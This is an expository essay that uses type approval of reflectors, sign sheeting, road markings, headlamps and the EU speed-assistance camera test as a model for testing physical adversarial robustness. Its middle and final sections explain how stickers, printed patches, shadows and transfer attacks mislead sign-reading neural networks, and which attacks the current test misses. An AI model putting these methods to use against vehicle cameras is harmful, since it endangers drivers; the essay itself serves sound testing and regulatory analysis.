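# Type approval of road equipment as a model for testing physical adversarial robustness

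## What type approval is and what a physical adversarial attack is

Type approval, also called homologation, is the official confirmation that a type of vehicle, or of a component such as a lamp, meets technical requirements. An authority grants it before the product goes on sale, after a test laboratory has measured samples against limits that the rules fix in advance. The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval, but the United States does not.

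A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object or scene that makes a computer vision system err. The usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people still read as a stop sign but the system classifies as a speed limit sign. Researchers have published attacks on traffic sign recognition since 2017, but there is no common test of how well an attack works or how well a system resists it.

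### From application to certificate

The red reflector on the back of a car is simple enough to follow through the whole procedure. Two legal texts set the procedure in Europe. The older is a treaty, the 1958 Agreement, under which countries adopt common technical regulations for vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2016) published its third revision. The other is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which governs approval and market surveillance in the member states. UN Regulation No. 150, one of the technical regulations under the treaty, sets the limits for the reflector. The Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 104/00—Retro-reflective Devices and Markings) 2026* (2026) reprints the September 2023 version of that regulation.

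The manufacturer applies for type approval, the approval authority decides whether to grant it, and a technical service appointed by the authority either runs the tests in its own laboratory or supervises them at the manufacturer's. In Germany, the approval authority is the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The treaty requires technical services to be free of influence from interested parties. A manufacturer may serve as its own technical service only where the relevant UN regulation allows it.

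The manufacturer applies to one authority in one country. For a reflector, the application contains drawings, samples and a short description of the materials. To stop manufacturers from shopping around, EU law bars them from submitting a type in one member state if another has refused it, and they must declare in each application that no member state has done so. If a product contains software, the authority and the technical service may inspect any code and algorithms they consider necessary.

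The treaty requires test samples that represent the type. If a type comes in several variants, the authority follows a principle the treaty calls "worst-casing": it selects the variant likely to do worst in the test and records its reasons. The reflector rules apply the same idea to the measurement. If a reflector has no marked top, the laboratory turns it about its axis until it finds the position that returns the least light, and that reading must still meet the required minimum.

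Regulation No. 150 asks for ten reflectors in the 2023 version. (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R150* lists a drafting proposal to cut the number to eight.) All ten spend 48 hours at 65 °C, after which the laboratory looks for distortion, checks the colour and takes one brightness reading from each, straight on. The brightest and the dimmest then go through the full set of angles, and the laboratory keeps those two in case of later questions. The other eight go in pairs through separate ordeals:

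- water, then motor fuel and lubricating oil
- corrosion, then abrasion of the rear face
- a check that the optical properties stay stable over time
- weathering

The pass criterion, the limit that decides the result, is a table of minimum values for the light the reflector sends back, in millicandelas per lux of light falling on it. A red reflector of the ordinary class must return at least 300 when the lamp shines on it straight on and the measuring device is a third of a degree away from the lamp. That is roughly the angle between a headlamp and the driver's eyes, seen from a reflector 100 metres away. The minimum falls to 200 when the light arrives from 10 degrees above or below, and to 100 when it arrives from 20 degrees to the side and 5 degrees above or below. When the measuring device is one and a half degrees from the lamp, as for a much closer driver, the minimum straight on is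 only 5. Because these minimums are set in advance, the laboratory does not have to judge whether a reflector is visible enough, and any competent laboratory testing the same sample should reach the same verdict.

If the samples pass, the authority issues a certificate and an approval number, and the product carries a circled E with the number of the approving country, such as 4 for the Netherlands. EU law requires the authority to refuse approval to a type that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every requirement. It also prohibits manufacturers from designing products that behave differently under test so that they pass but do not comply in normal use.

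### After the certificate

A certificate describes the samples tested, so continuing checks, known as conformity of production, are needed to verify that the units sold to the public match the approved type. This process begins before approval, because the authority may not issue a certificate until it is satisfied that the factory has adequate controls. After approval, the reflector's manufacturer must test random samples from its own batches for brightness, colour and resistance to water. It must set its acceptance criteria so that, with 95 per cent confidence, its products have at least a 0.95 probability of passing an official spot check.

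In the spot check, an inspector picks four reflectors at random and measures two. If both meet the limits, the check ends. Otherwise, the inspector measures the other two. If the result is poor, the manufacturer must correct production and have a new sample of four checked within two months. If the reflectors keep failing, the manufacturer loses the approval.

The European Union adds outside checks. The approving authority tests samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless the rules for the product set another interval. If a test procedure allows a range of values, the inspectors must choose one at random. Separate market surveillance authorities test vehicles already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, with a minimum of five. The European Commission can also order its own tests, but it may not use the technical service that did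 the original ones.

The system is worth its cost to manufacturers because countries recognize each other's approvals. Under the treaty, every country that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals that another has granted under it, with no further testing or paperwork. EU authorities accept UN approvals in place of their own where the UN and EU rules cover the same subject. A manufacturer can therefore enter dozens of markets with one laboratory's measurements of ten reflectors, but an error by one authority can also affect all of those markets.

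If a country finds that approved products do not meet the requirements, it informs the country that issued the approval. The issuing country must suspend or withdraw the approval if the fault is not corrected within three months, a deadline that can be extended once by up to three more. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime. Inside the EU, authorities can also order a recall. A member state that takes such a step must say whether the product broke the rules or the rules themselves were inadequate. If the rules were inadequate, for example because a test measured the wrong thing, the Commission must propose an amendment.

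### Self-certification and road signs

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own products. *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the agency approves nothing in advance and that the law requires manufacturers to exercise "reasonable care" when they certify. Federal standards still set performance limits, including for lamps and reflectors. Official testing begins after products go on sale. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* (2013), the agency buys cars from dealers, picks equipment at random from factories, warehouses and shops, and sends them to contract laboratories. A failure triggers an investigation that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2020) has also restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern its own compliance tests, so manufacturers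 may establish compliance by other means. A regulator can therefore set limits in advance without approving products before sale, and a test for adversarial robustness could work the same way.

Road signs and road markings follow a third route. EU law treats them as construction products because they are part of the road. Certification involves type tests and factory checks much like those for a reflector, but different legislation applies and different bodies are in charge.

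None of these arrangements was developed for software that learns from examples. Taylor Wessing reported in February 2026 that the EU had no vehicle rules specific to AI, and that the EU's AI Act applies only indirectly to systems covered by type approval. The UN's 2026 regulations on automated driving rely heavily on audits and safety cases.

### How a sticker misleads a camera

A sign-reading system finds the sign in the camera image (detection) and decides which sign it is (classification). Neural networks now do most of this work. Such a network learns from thousands of labelled pictures to turn the numbers that make up an image into a score for each possible answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) surveys the ways researchers have made these networks fail. It describes signs as a tempting target because anyone can print one and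 because a distance sensor such as lidar cannot correct a camera that misreads what a sign shows.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. One of the earliest recipes, the fast gradient sign method, fits on a line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the method moves each pixel a small step ε in that direction. Each change is inconspicuous, but the image has many thousands of pixels, and their effects on the loss add up. Later methods repeat the step many times.

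An attacker on the street cannot adjust every pixel the camera records, as they could in an image file, and does not know from what distance or in what light the camera will see the sign. Researchers dealt with the first difficulty by confining the change to one region, where it may be as visible as they like. This produces an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed to cause an error and attached to an object. They dealt with the second by computing the pattern against many views at once. In one method, expectation over transformation, a computer repeatedly rotates, shifts, rescales and brightens the altered image at random, and searches for the pattern that works best on average across these versions.

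The stop sign with stickers comes from Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who argued that artificial transformations capture too little of the physical world. They therefore also used photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They restricted the pattern to a few black and white rectangles that could pass for graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Their network, trained on American signs, classified the altered sign as a speed limit 45 sign. In 2018 they also proposed a two-stage protocol of stationary laboratory tests followed by drive-by tests.

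The claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's internal weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only show the system images and observe its outputs. A transfer attack avoids the need for the target's weights by using a substitute network. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues collected a target network's outputs on their images, trained their own network to imitate them, and found that an attack computed on the imitation also worked against the original. Transfer attacks matter for cars because a manufacturer can't rule out attacks just by keeping its network secret.

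The attacker's capabilities vary just as much. Pavlitska and colleagues list attacks that reprint the whole face of the sign, add a few stickers, cast a shadow on it or put a translucent film over the camera lens. All but the film, which requires access to the victim's car, need only a visit to the roadside. Some attackers want any wrong answer and others a particular one. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. Two papers can therefore both report success against "a stop sign" and have almost none of these things in common.

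### Two kinds of claim

A standard for this field might support the claim that an attack works in the physical world or the claim that a system withstands attacks. The two claims need different evidence.

Let S(a) be the success rate of an attack a on a given system over a stated set of distances, angles and lighting conditions. This is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, counting only trials where the system reads the unaltered sign correctly. The attack claim is that S(a*) ≥ s for one pattern a*, where s is high enough to be a concern. A single working set of stickers supports this claim if the test conditions resemble those on a road. The robustness claim is that S(a) ≤ r for every attack a in some class A. Testing a hundred attacks gives the highest success rate among those hundred, but the most effective attack in A may succeed more often, and how much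 more often cannot be determined from the tests.

An early dispute over stop signs illustrates the difference. Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested two widely used object detectors on the altered stop signs known at the time, and the detectors still found the signs. The researchers concluded that "standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs". Soon afterwards they produced a sign that fooled one of the two detectors, and the same sign, unmodified, also fooled a newer version of the other. Their earlier measurements were sound, and they were right to write "currently", because the detectors had withstood only a short list of attacks. The verdict also depends largely on how the class A is defined. The new attack needed large, plainly visible changes to the sign, so a detector that failed against it might still deserve a certificate limited to small stickers.

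Type approval also makes broad claims from small samples. The reflector's certificate covers every unit the factory will make and a whole cone of viewing angles, based on ten samples and a handful of readings. That inference is reasonable because brightness usually changes gradually with viewing angle, factory controls keep the units alike, and rain and sunlight are not aimed at the one angle at which a reflector fails. An attacker deliberately looks for failures, and may start from the published test. Can testing in the laboratory and in the field, with a limit fixed in advance, still make claims about attacks and robustness comparable across systems and research groups?

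## Signs, road markings and headlamps: laboratory measurement followed by trials on the road

How bright a road sign looks at night depends on the car's distance, the height of its headlamps and driver, and the angle at which the sign faces them. Laboratories cannot measure every combination, so the committees that write the standards choose a few, specify the angles to a fraction of a degree and set a minimum brightness for each. Laboratories then expose the same materials to weather or traffic and measure them again at the same angles.

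### Sign faces

Most signs carry a retroreflective sheeting, a film of glass beads or tiny prisms that returns headlamp light towards the lamp. Laboratories describe it by its coefficient of retroreflection:

R_A = I / (E · A)

Here I is the luminous intensity, in candelas, that the sheeting sends towards the observer, E is the illuminance, in lux, on a plane perpendicular to the incoming light, and A is the area of the sheeting in square metres. One square metre of sheeting with an R_A of 250, lit at one lux, looks as bright to the driver as a 250-candela lamp. Dividing by E and A removes the effect of lamp strength and sample size, so laboratories with different equipment can get the same figure.

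Sørensen (2004), in *Test methods for the coefficient of retroreflection of microprismatic sheeting materials*, explains that a complete description of the geometry needs four angles. By convention, laboratories vary only two and hold the others at zero. The observation angle, between the lamp and the driver's eye as in the test of the car reflector, represents the distance to the sign. If the driver's eyes are 0.55 metres above the headlamp, an observation angle of 0.2° corresponds to a sign about 160 metres away, 0.5° to about 63 metres and 2° to about 16 metres. The entrance angle is how obliquely the light strikes the sign.

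Europe and the United States chose slightly different angles for measuring signs. The European standard is EN 12899-1, *Fixed, vertical road traffic signs* (2007), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The 2007 edition is still in force, and the British version, BSI's *Fixed, vertical road traffic signs* (2007), includes corrections up to March 2025. *What are the retroreflection standards for road traffic signs, high visibility clothing*, by the instrument maker Screening Eagle, lists the European standard's observation angles as 0.2°, 0.33° and 2°, and its entrance angles as 5°, 30° and 40°. The American specification is D4956, from the standards body ASTM. The minimums below, for white sheeting, are from the 2019 edition, *Standard Specification for Retroreflective Sheeting for Traffic Control*, which ASTM replaced with a new edition on 1 July 2026.

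| Type of sheeting (white) | 0.2° observation, −4° entrance | 0.2°, +30° | 0.5°, −4° | 0.5°, +30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, "engineering grade" | 70 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| III, "high-intensity" | 250 | 150 | 95 | 65 |
| VIII, prismatic | 700 | 325 | 250 | 115 |
| IX, prismatic | 380 | 215 | 240 | 135 |
| XI, prismatic | 580 | 220 | 420 | 150 |

(Minimum R_A in candelas per lux per square metre.)

To pass, three samples must average at least the minimum, and none may fall below 80 per cent of it. The samples spend 24 hours at 23 °C and 50 per cent humidity before the test.

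No type of sheeting has the highest minimum at every angle in the table. Type VIII has the highest at 0.2°, the long-distance view, but at 0.5° Type XI must return far more light than Type VIII. A buyer who looked only at the 0.2° column would choose the wrong sheeting for a sign that drivers read from 60 metres. ASTM warns that the type numbers are not a ranking and that sheeting, especially prismatic sheeting, may behave differently outside the listed geometries. Buyers who need data for other angles must get it separately. The specification does not cover the inks and overlay films that turn blank sheeting into a finished sign, and it sets no minimum for signs already on the road.

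The German standards body DIN has criticised this convention because the fixed angles represent real traffic only to a limited extent and too little is known about the effect of rotating the material. CEN's *Fixed vertical road traffic signs*, a draft of 2008, would have had laboratories vary the two neglected angles as well and combine the readings into a single index for each kind of use, always for the driver of a passenger car. The draft acknowledged that this system was complex but argued that it had to be, because no one material can make signs legible in every position. CEN abandoned the draft in 2011. The simpler convention remains in use despite its known limitations, and laboratories that use it can check each other's results because it specifies exactly which view to measure.

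### Ageing

New sheeting that meets the table may fade or crack within a few years. Under the 2019 edition of D4956, the tester mounts two panels at each outdoor site, on racks tilted at 45° and facing the equator, in specified types of climate. The panels stay there for 36 months if the sheeting is for permanent signs (24 months for Type I), or 12 months if it is for roadworks. The laboratory then washes and dries them, leaves them at room temperature for at least two hours, and measures them again at 0.2° and both entrance angles. The average must meet a separate set of minimums for weathered material, and the sheeting must not have cracked, blistered or curled appreciably. The standard does not require new readings at 0.5°, so the test of aged material covers only the long-distance view.

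Outdoor weathering tests take 36 months. Cabinets with xenon lamps can age a sample faster, but ASTM allows their use only for a preliminary judgment until the outdoor results arrive. Because the outdoor tests are slow, manufacturers repeat them less often than the others, and the specification leaves the buyer to decide whether a result from old samples still applies to the sheeting now on sale. The responsible subcommittee began work on the weathering clauses in July 2023, according to ASTM's *Revision of D4956-19 Standard Specification for Retroreflective Sheeting for Traffic Control* (2023), so the 2026 edition may not keep the 36-month rule.

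Elsewhere laboratory ageing counts for more. Ketola notes in *Laboratory-Accelerated Versus Outdoor Weathering for Retroreflective Sheeting Specifications* that testers use accelerated weathering in place of outdoor exposure. One European technical approval, *ETA 13/0253*, issued by the German building authority DIBt, lists visibility after artificial weathering as its durability test. The approval assumes a working life of ten years rather than deriving it from ten years of observation.

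### Road markings: classes instead of one limit

A painted line lies almost flat to the beam of a headlamp, so laboratories describe it by a different quantity, the coefficient of retroreflected luminance:

R_L = L / E

L is the luminance (brightness per unit area) of the line in the driver's direction, and E is the illuminance at the line on a plane at right angles to the beam. The usual unit of R_L is the millicandela per square metre per lux. The New Zealand specification, NZTA (2009), requires an instrument with "30 metre geometry", meaning an entrance angle of 88.76° and an observation angle of 1.05°. These angles represent a car whose headlamp is 0.65 metres above the road and whose driver's eyes are at 1.2 metres, with both directed at a spot 30 metres ahead. European instruments use the same geometry. A lorry driver sits higher and usually gets less light back from the same line,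 a difference that R_L does not measure.

CEN publishes its standards for markings under a shared title, so the numbers tell them apart. EN 1436, CEN's *Road marking materials* (2018), defines what a marking in service should achieve. It contains ladders of classes, and the road authority decides which rung to require:

- Dry, at night: at least 100, 150, 200 or 300 for white permanent markings, in classes R2 to R5.
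- Wet: six classes from 25 to 150, measured one minute after the tester floods the surface.
- In rain: the same six values, after at least five minutes of uniform rain at 20 millimetres an hour.
- Skid resistance: five classes from 45 to 65 on a pendulum tester, which drags a rubber slider over the wet surface.

The standard has further classes for daylight brightness and colour. "Visible in the rain" is too vague to test, so the standard specifies a reading of at least 50 after five minutes of rain at 20 millimetres an hour. It does not guarantee performance in a cloudburst or in drizzle on a dirty road.

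Glass beads on the surface of a marking improve retroreflection and grit improves grip, but a marking usually cannot have a high class for both. An authority must therefore set priorities, as CEN makes clear. It must also write its own rules on how to allow for measurement error when it decides whether a marking has passed. A single reading may be misleading, because fresh markings can carry loose beads or an oily film for days or weeks, and the value on a given day varies with season, traffic and weather.

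Each ladder also has a class zero, in which the authority requests no value. This is convenient, but it can make products harder to compare. Road studs, the small reflectors set into the road surface, had a similar class for durability. Some manufacturers obtained the CE mark, which products need for sale in the European Union, after a road test, and others obtained it without one. Buyers were therefore comparing identical marks that stood for different amounts of testing. CEN's *SIST EN 1463-1:2009* (2009) describes the resulting market as unsatisfactory and proposes to abolish the class.

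### Wear on a turntable

A laboratory can test how long a marking lasts by wearing it out with a machine. EN 13197, CEN's *Road marking materials* (2014), specifies a turntable 6.4 metres across on which loaded car tyres roll over plates coated with the marking. CEN confirmed this edition in a review that ended in April 2025.

The test fixes the tyres, the load, the inflation pressure and the texture of the plates. CEN's *Road marking materials* (2010), a draft first circulated in 2008, specifies the conditions in detail to limit variation. It gives the turntable a speed range of 5 to 90 kilometres an hour and a maximum load of 4,000 newtons per wheel. It sets the steering angle to within a sixth of a degree, because a slightly turned wheel scrubs the marking as it rolls. Each test starts with new tyres. Brushes, air jets or vacuum cleaners remove loose particles that would otherwise stick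 to the rubber and cause extra wear. The measured area of the marking must be at least 800 square centimetres, because small patches give unreliable results.

Even so, the draft could not specify the tyre, because tyre makers keep changing their compounds and tread patterns. The committee solved the problem with a control plate, a standard plate with a standard marking whose behaviour the laboratory already knows. The plate goes round with the samples in every run. If it wears too much or too little, something is wrong with the run, regardless of the results on the other plates. Before the laboratory may use a new model of tyre, the tyre must reproduce the known result on the control plate over about two million wheel passages. The laboratory can thus replace a part it cannot fully describe and still show that its results are comparable with the old ones.

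### Trials on the road

EN 1824, CEN's *Road marking materials* (2020), covers the road trials that follow laboratory measurement. A test authority lays markings on a public road and lets ordinary traffic drive over them. It cannot control the weather or traffic, so it chooses a suitable site and records the conditions in predefined classes.

The road should be straight and flat, without junctions or quarry exits that would bring dirt. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the vehicles must be heavy. The surface must be asphalt at least a year old, since trials on concrete do not give repeatable results. The tester assigns the site to one of four climate classes and measures the depth of the surface texture to assign it to one of four roughness classes. A site with a mild oceanic climate moves from class C2 to C3 if snowploughs have cleared it 20 times or more during the trial.

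For each product, a crew usually paints at least three lines across the lane. Wheels run mostly in two tracks, so different points along the same line receive different amounts of traffic. The tester counts the wheel passages and picks measuring areas that match the desired class, from P0 (up to 50,000 passages) to P7 (four million, give or take 400,000). The tester takes the first measurements 3 to 14 days after the marking is opened to traffic. The tester measures permanent markings again after a full year, or after ten months if these include the winter, using the same quantities as in EN 1436. Temporary markings have shorter trials and, since November 2025, their own standard, EN 18124 (CEN, *Road marking materials*, 2025).

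Reports give the test classes along with the result. A report might state that a white line still reached R3 after a million wheel passages, in climate class C3, on a surface of roughness class RG2. An engineer in another country can compare that line with a local product tested under the same classes, and can see when the classes differ and the results are not comparable.

Trials also show how much a marking's performance depends on the way it is applied. Under EN 1824, any change to the materials, dosage or instructions makes it a new marking that needs its own results. The organiser checks how much the machine puts down in three successive runs and must reject the machine if its rate in any run differs from the average by more than 20 per cent.

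In the United States, the states share trials of road markings through the product evaluation programme of AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. A host state provides a test deck, a stretch of road in normal use where crews lay competing products side by side across the lane. Inspectors return over two years or more to measure retroreflection and judge how much of each line is left. AASHTO publishes the data but does not approve products. Each state sets its own pass criterion, so a single trial can serve states with different brightness requirements.

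### How far laboratory wear predicts the road

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) has tested markings for approval since 1957, according to BASt's *Turntable road-marking test system (RPA)*, and has used the turntable since 1989. Samples undergo up to four million wheel passages, which BASt equates with up to four years of use, depending on traffic density.

The conversion from passages to years is only rough. Four million passages in four years is about 2,700 a day, whereas on an EN 1824 site that reaches class P7 within a year, the same point on the road takes about 11,000 a day. One run of the turntable can therefore represent one year on a busy road or four on a quieter one, so a figure in "years of use" means little without the traffic level. The turntable reproduces the rolling of tyres well, but it stands in an air-conditioned room and so omits sunlight, frost and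 snowploughs, which act on a line whether or not anyone drives over it. An EN 1824 trial of a permanent marking always includes a winter, and where studded tyres are in use, the test period must end with the summer so that the markings can recover.

Measurement error limits any comparison between the two stages. The Swedish road and transport research institute, VTI (2011), tested mobile instruments that measure the retroreflection of markings from a moving vehicle. One instrument's errors were so large that the researchers judged them unrepresentative and excluded them. For the other three, repeated readings by the same instrument agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, but the uncertainty was 7 to 15 per cent, so consistent readings can still be inaccurate.

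For a marking with a true value of 150, the boundary of class R3, an error of 15 per cent means a reading anywhere from about 128 to 173. An instrument with that error can distinguish an R2 line at 110 from an R4 line at 220, but it cannot reliably show whether a line close to 150 is above or below it. It also cannot show that a turntable prediction was wrong by 10 per cent. Part of the disagreement came from the markings themselves. VTI points out that the instruments read different areas of the line, and a worn line is rarely even.

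The evidence supports using the turntable to compare products and reject poor ones, but there is much less support for using it to predict service life. The outdoor racks and road trials remain necessary because no laboratory has reproduced all the conditions of a winter in a machine.

### Headlamps

A headlamp emits its own light, so the laboratory doesn't have to choose a lamp to illuminate it. The laboratory mounts the headlamp on a goniometer, a stand that turns it through precise angles, and a light meter, usually 25 metres away, records the intensity in each prescribed direction. Under UN Regulation No. 149, these directions correspond to places on an imaginary road. A dipped beam may not exceed 350 candelas at the point called B50L, which lies 0.57° above the lamp's axis and 3.43° to the left. At 50 metres, that is half a metre above the lamp and three metres to the side, about where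 an oncoming driver's eyes would be. Other points have minimum intensities, so a lamp that is too dim fails.

These measurements are not enough for an adaptive driving beam, which keeps the main beam on and darkens only the part that would dazzle other drivers. The car finds those drivers with a camera, and even a perfect lamp will dazzle anyone the camera misses. Regulators have therefore had to test the whole system in a moving car, and they have done so in two very different ways.

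UN Regulation No. 48 includes a night test drive through towns and along motorways and country roads, during which the technical service judges whether the beam adapts without causing discomfort, distraction or glare. The test sets no limit in lux on the light reaching other drivers' eyes, so the result depends on the engineers' judgment and the traffic they meet.

NHTSA considered this approach too subjective, because American law requires safety standards to be objective. When it allowed adaptive beams in February 2022, it prescribed a track test with numerical limits. The car drives towards or past stationary fixtures that carry the lamps of another vehicle, on straight and curved sections, while light meters measure the light that would reach that vehicle's driver. For an oncoming driver, the illuminance may not exceed 3.1 lux at 15 to 30 metres, 1.8 lux at 30 to 60 metres, 0.6 lux at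 60 to 120 metres and 0.3 lux at 120 to 220 metres. The rule allows brief peaks above these limits if they last no more than a tenth of a second or one metre of travel. Separate laboratory tests cover the lamp itself.

Two laboratories can compare readings of 0.6 lux taken on different tracks, but two teams driving different routes on different evenings cannot compare their impressions in the same way. The UN drive does include street lighting, shiny signs, hills and unplanned encounters with road users, while the fixtures on an American track represent only a few vehicles in known places. NHTSA's first proposal, in 2018, was closer to real traffic because it used a range of actual vehicles, some of them moving. Manufacturers objected that the results would vary too much between runs, and the agency changed to fixtures.

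## The EU approval test for cameras that read speed limits

The European Union requires both a track test with numerical limits and a drive in real traffic for systems that read speed limit signs, whereas regulators chose one or the other for adaptive headlamps. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), compulsory in new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, shows the driver the current speed limit and gives a warning or reduces engine power if the driver exceeds it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the approval test. The car first passes signs that the tester has put up, then drives a long route on public roads. Most attacks on road signs target the task this regulation tests, so it is an obvious starting point for a robustness test.

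Manufacturers may choose how the car finds the speed limit. It can read signs with a camera, look up the road in a digital map, receive signals from roadside equipment or combine these methods. The European Commission considers the combination of a camera, satellite positioning and an up-to-date map to be the state of the art. The tester checks only the number the car displays, whichever method produced it.

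### Signs that are not on the map

For the first stage, the technical service chooses at least three different signs that show a number, including ordinary and electronic ones, and decides where to put them. The test is meant to imitate roadworks, where a temporary sign overrides the map. The car's map must therefore not include the test signs when the run begins, and on a public road the test signs must differ from the signs that normally stand there. If the local authority objects, the technical service must run the test elsewhere.

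The driver keeps to the middle of the lane and passes each sign at a steady speed above the limit it shows. The road is flat, the sign is in clear view for at least one second, and no other sign is in view at the same time. The car must display the right number no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign, a distance of 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. The car fails the test if any number is wrong or late.

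This is a strict criterion applied to a very small sample. If the car drives past three signs once each and reads each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it passes the test with probability p³. A system that misreads one sign in ten would pass 73 per cent of the time, and one that misreads one in five would still pass about half the time. The regulation catalogues the signs used in each member state, and the manufacturer only has to submit documents for those that the technical service does not test.

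A similar test covers signs that imply a speed limit without stating one, such as those that end a restriction. For this test, the technical service may use existing roadside signs and may take the results from the second stage.

The manufacturer and the technical service can also agree to replace the track runs with a laboratory procedure "that has been shown to be equivalent", but the clause sets no measure of equivalence. The rules for the road-marking turntable are stricter on this point, because a new model of tyre must first reproduce a known result on a control plate.

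The first stage also limits the precautions a manufacturer can take against false signs. The simplest precaution, ignoring any sign that is not on the map, would fail the test because the test consists entirely of such signs. The European Commission says that a numerical sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the car. A manufacturer can still filter out numbers that no road in the country uses, but filtering out an unexpected but plausible limit, such as 80, would risk failure at the roadworks that the test imitates.

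### 400 kilometres on public roads

The second stage is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads in the EU. The technical service and the manufacturer may agree to stop after 300 kilometres if the score has stayed within 5 per cent either way over the last 50 kilometres. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (including dual carriageways) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15 per cent of the driving must be in darkness. The route ends where it began, and a stretch driven twice in the same direction counts once.

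The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on an outline of the route before the drive. They must choose it so that the result depends on the system and not on "an extreme route choice". Because the manufacturer knows this outline in advance, it could check its map along the likely roads, which would make the result less representative of roads elsewhere. The technical service may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test. To cover the rest of the Union, the manufacturer must identify difficult situations in the member states and explain in writing how the system handles them.

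The score is the share of the distance over which the car had the right limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) · 100 %

TP_D stands for "true positive distance". The total, d_total, is the distance over which a sign or signal indicated the limit or the national default limit applied, and d_correct is the part of it over which the system had the correct value. The car must score at least 90 per cent overall and at least 80 per cent on each type of road. A car might, for example, produce these results:

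| Type of road | Distance (km) | Correct (km) | Score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 120 | 92 | 77% | 80% |
| Non-urban | 140 | 135 | 96% | 80% |
| Motorway | 140 | 138 | 99% | 80% |
| Total | 400 | 365 | 91% | 90% |

This car meets the overall minimum but fails in town, where it needed 96 correct kilometres. Without the separate minimums, its good results on the motorway would have made up for the poor ones in town.

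The average can hide an attack in the same way. Suppose someone alters one sign on the route, and the car shows the wrong limit for two kilometres until it reaches the next sign. The overall score falls by 2/400, or half a percentage point. If the sign is in town, the urban score falls by 2/120, or 1.7 points. A car that would otherwise score 98 per cent on every type of road could show the wrong limit for another 32 kilometres and still score 90 per cent overall. It could therefore pass even if the attack worked at sixteen such signs spread across the route.

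The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a car that shows 60 in a 50 zone loses as much per kilometre as one that shows 130. An average of this kind is a reasonable basis for claims about the information drivers usually receive, but claims about attacks have to be based on the worst case, because the attacker picks the sign.

The regulation addresses ageing more than attacks. The manufacturer must keep the system as reliable as required for 14 years after building the car. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. At periodic roadworthiness tests, inspectors can check the failure warning light and, where the car's electronics allow it, the integrity of the software, but they do not have to show the car any signs.

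### Which attacks fall outside the test

Even the half point in the example might never appear in the score. The car has to read signs correctly only if they meet four conditions:

- a standard design and size
- a standard position
- no significant damage, such as fading, bending, cracking or vandalism, that "materially affects their visual properties"
- nothing covering them, even in part

The requirement also does not apply in direct blinding sunlight or in weather that makes signs hard to see, such as fog, heavy rain or snow. The definition of d_total refers back to all these conditions. A stretch of road whose sign fails one of them therefore seems to be excluded from the calculation, in which case the altered sign would not count against the car.

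Stickers are the clearest case because they cover part of the sign. The clause on damage is harder to apply to them. A few pale marks may make no difference to a driver but cause a neural network to misread the sign, and the regulation does not specify whether damage is judged by its effect on the driver or on the network. A sign face that an attacker has reprinted with a computed pattern would probably fail the condition on standard design.

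Other attacks appear to fall within the requirement as written. A shadow cast on a sign neither damages nor covers it, and the system must work in all lighting except direct blinding sunlight. An appearing attack, such as a false sign at the roadside, leaves the genuine sign intact, so the stretch still counts towards d_total, and any distance driven with the false limit on display counts as an error. A film over the camera lens comes under a separate clause, which requires a warning light when the system detects an obscured sensor.

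These distinctions have little effect on approvals today, because the technical service puts up undamaged signs and an agreed route is unlikely to include a false one. They would matter to anyone extending the test, because a regulator could add shadows or false signs as new test cases under the existing requirement but would have to change the requirement to include stickers.

### Why responsibility stays with the driver

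In recital 6 of the regulation's preamble, the European Commission lists vandalised and manipulated signs among the sources of ambiguous information, along with missing signs, bad weather and complicated restrictions. It concludes that the driver is always responsible for obeying traffic rules and that ISA is "a best-effort driver assistance system".

There is a good case for this because ISA only assists, and a driver who can see the real sign can disregard a wrong number. A warning sound lasts no more than five seconds. If the car limits the speed, the driver can override the limit by pressing harder on the accelerator. The driver can also switch the whole system off until the next start. An error caused by a sticker is therefore much less dangerous than the same error in a car with no driver.

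The exclusions also make the test easier to repeat. "Vandalism" can mean anything from one sticker to a coat of black paint, so two laboratories that each vandalised a sign in their own way would be running different tests. Manufacturers also do not maintain the signs, and the Commission encourages member states to place them correctly and to mark the start and end of speed zones clearly.

The Commission also reasons, in Recital 8, that the requirements should not demand more than an average human driver could do. This justifies excluding signs that nobody can read, but it does not justify excluding signs altered by the usual sticker attack, which people can still read without difficulty.

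One drawback is that approval provides no evidence about how a camera handles altered signs. A manufacturer that makes its camera harder to fool gets no credit for it, and buyers cannot use the approval to tell its cars from ones that a printed pattern would easily mislead. The regulation does address interference with the car itself. Unless inspectors have a second way to check that ISA is working, the manufacturer must explain to the technical service, in confidence, how it guards against simple unauthorised modification. The regulation imposes no similar duty for interference with signs.

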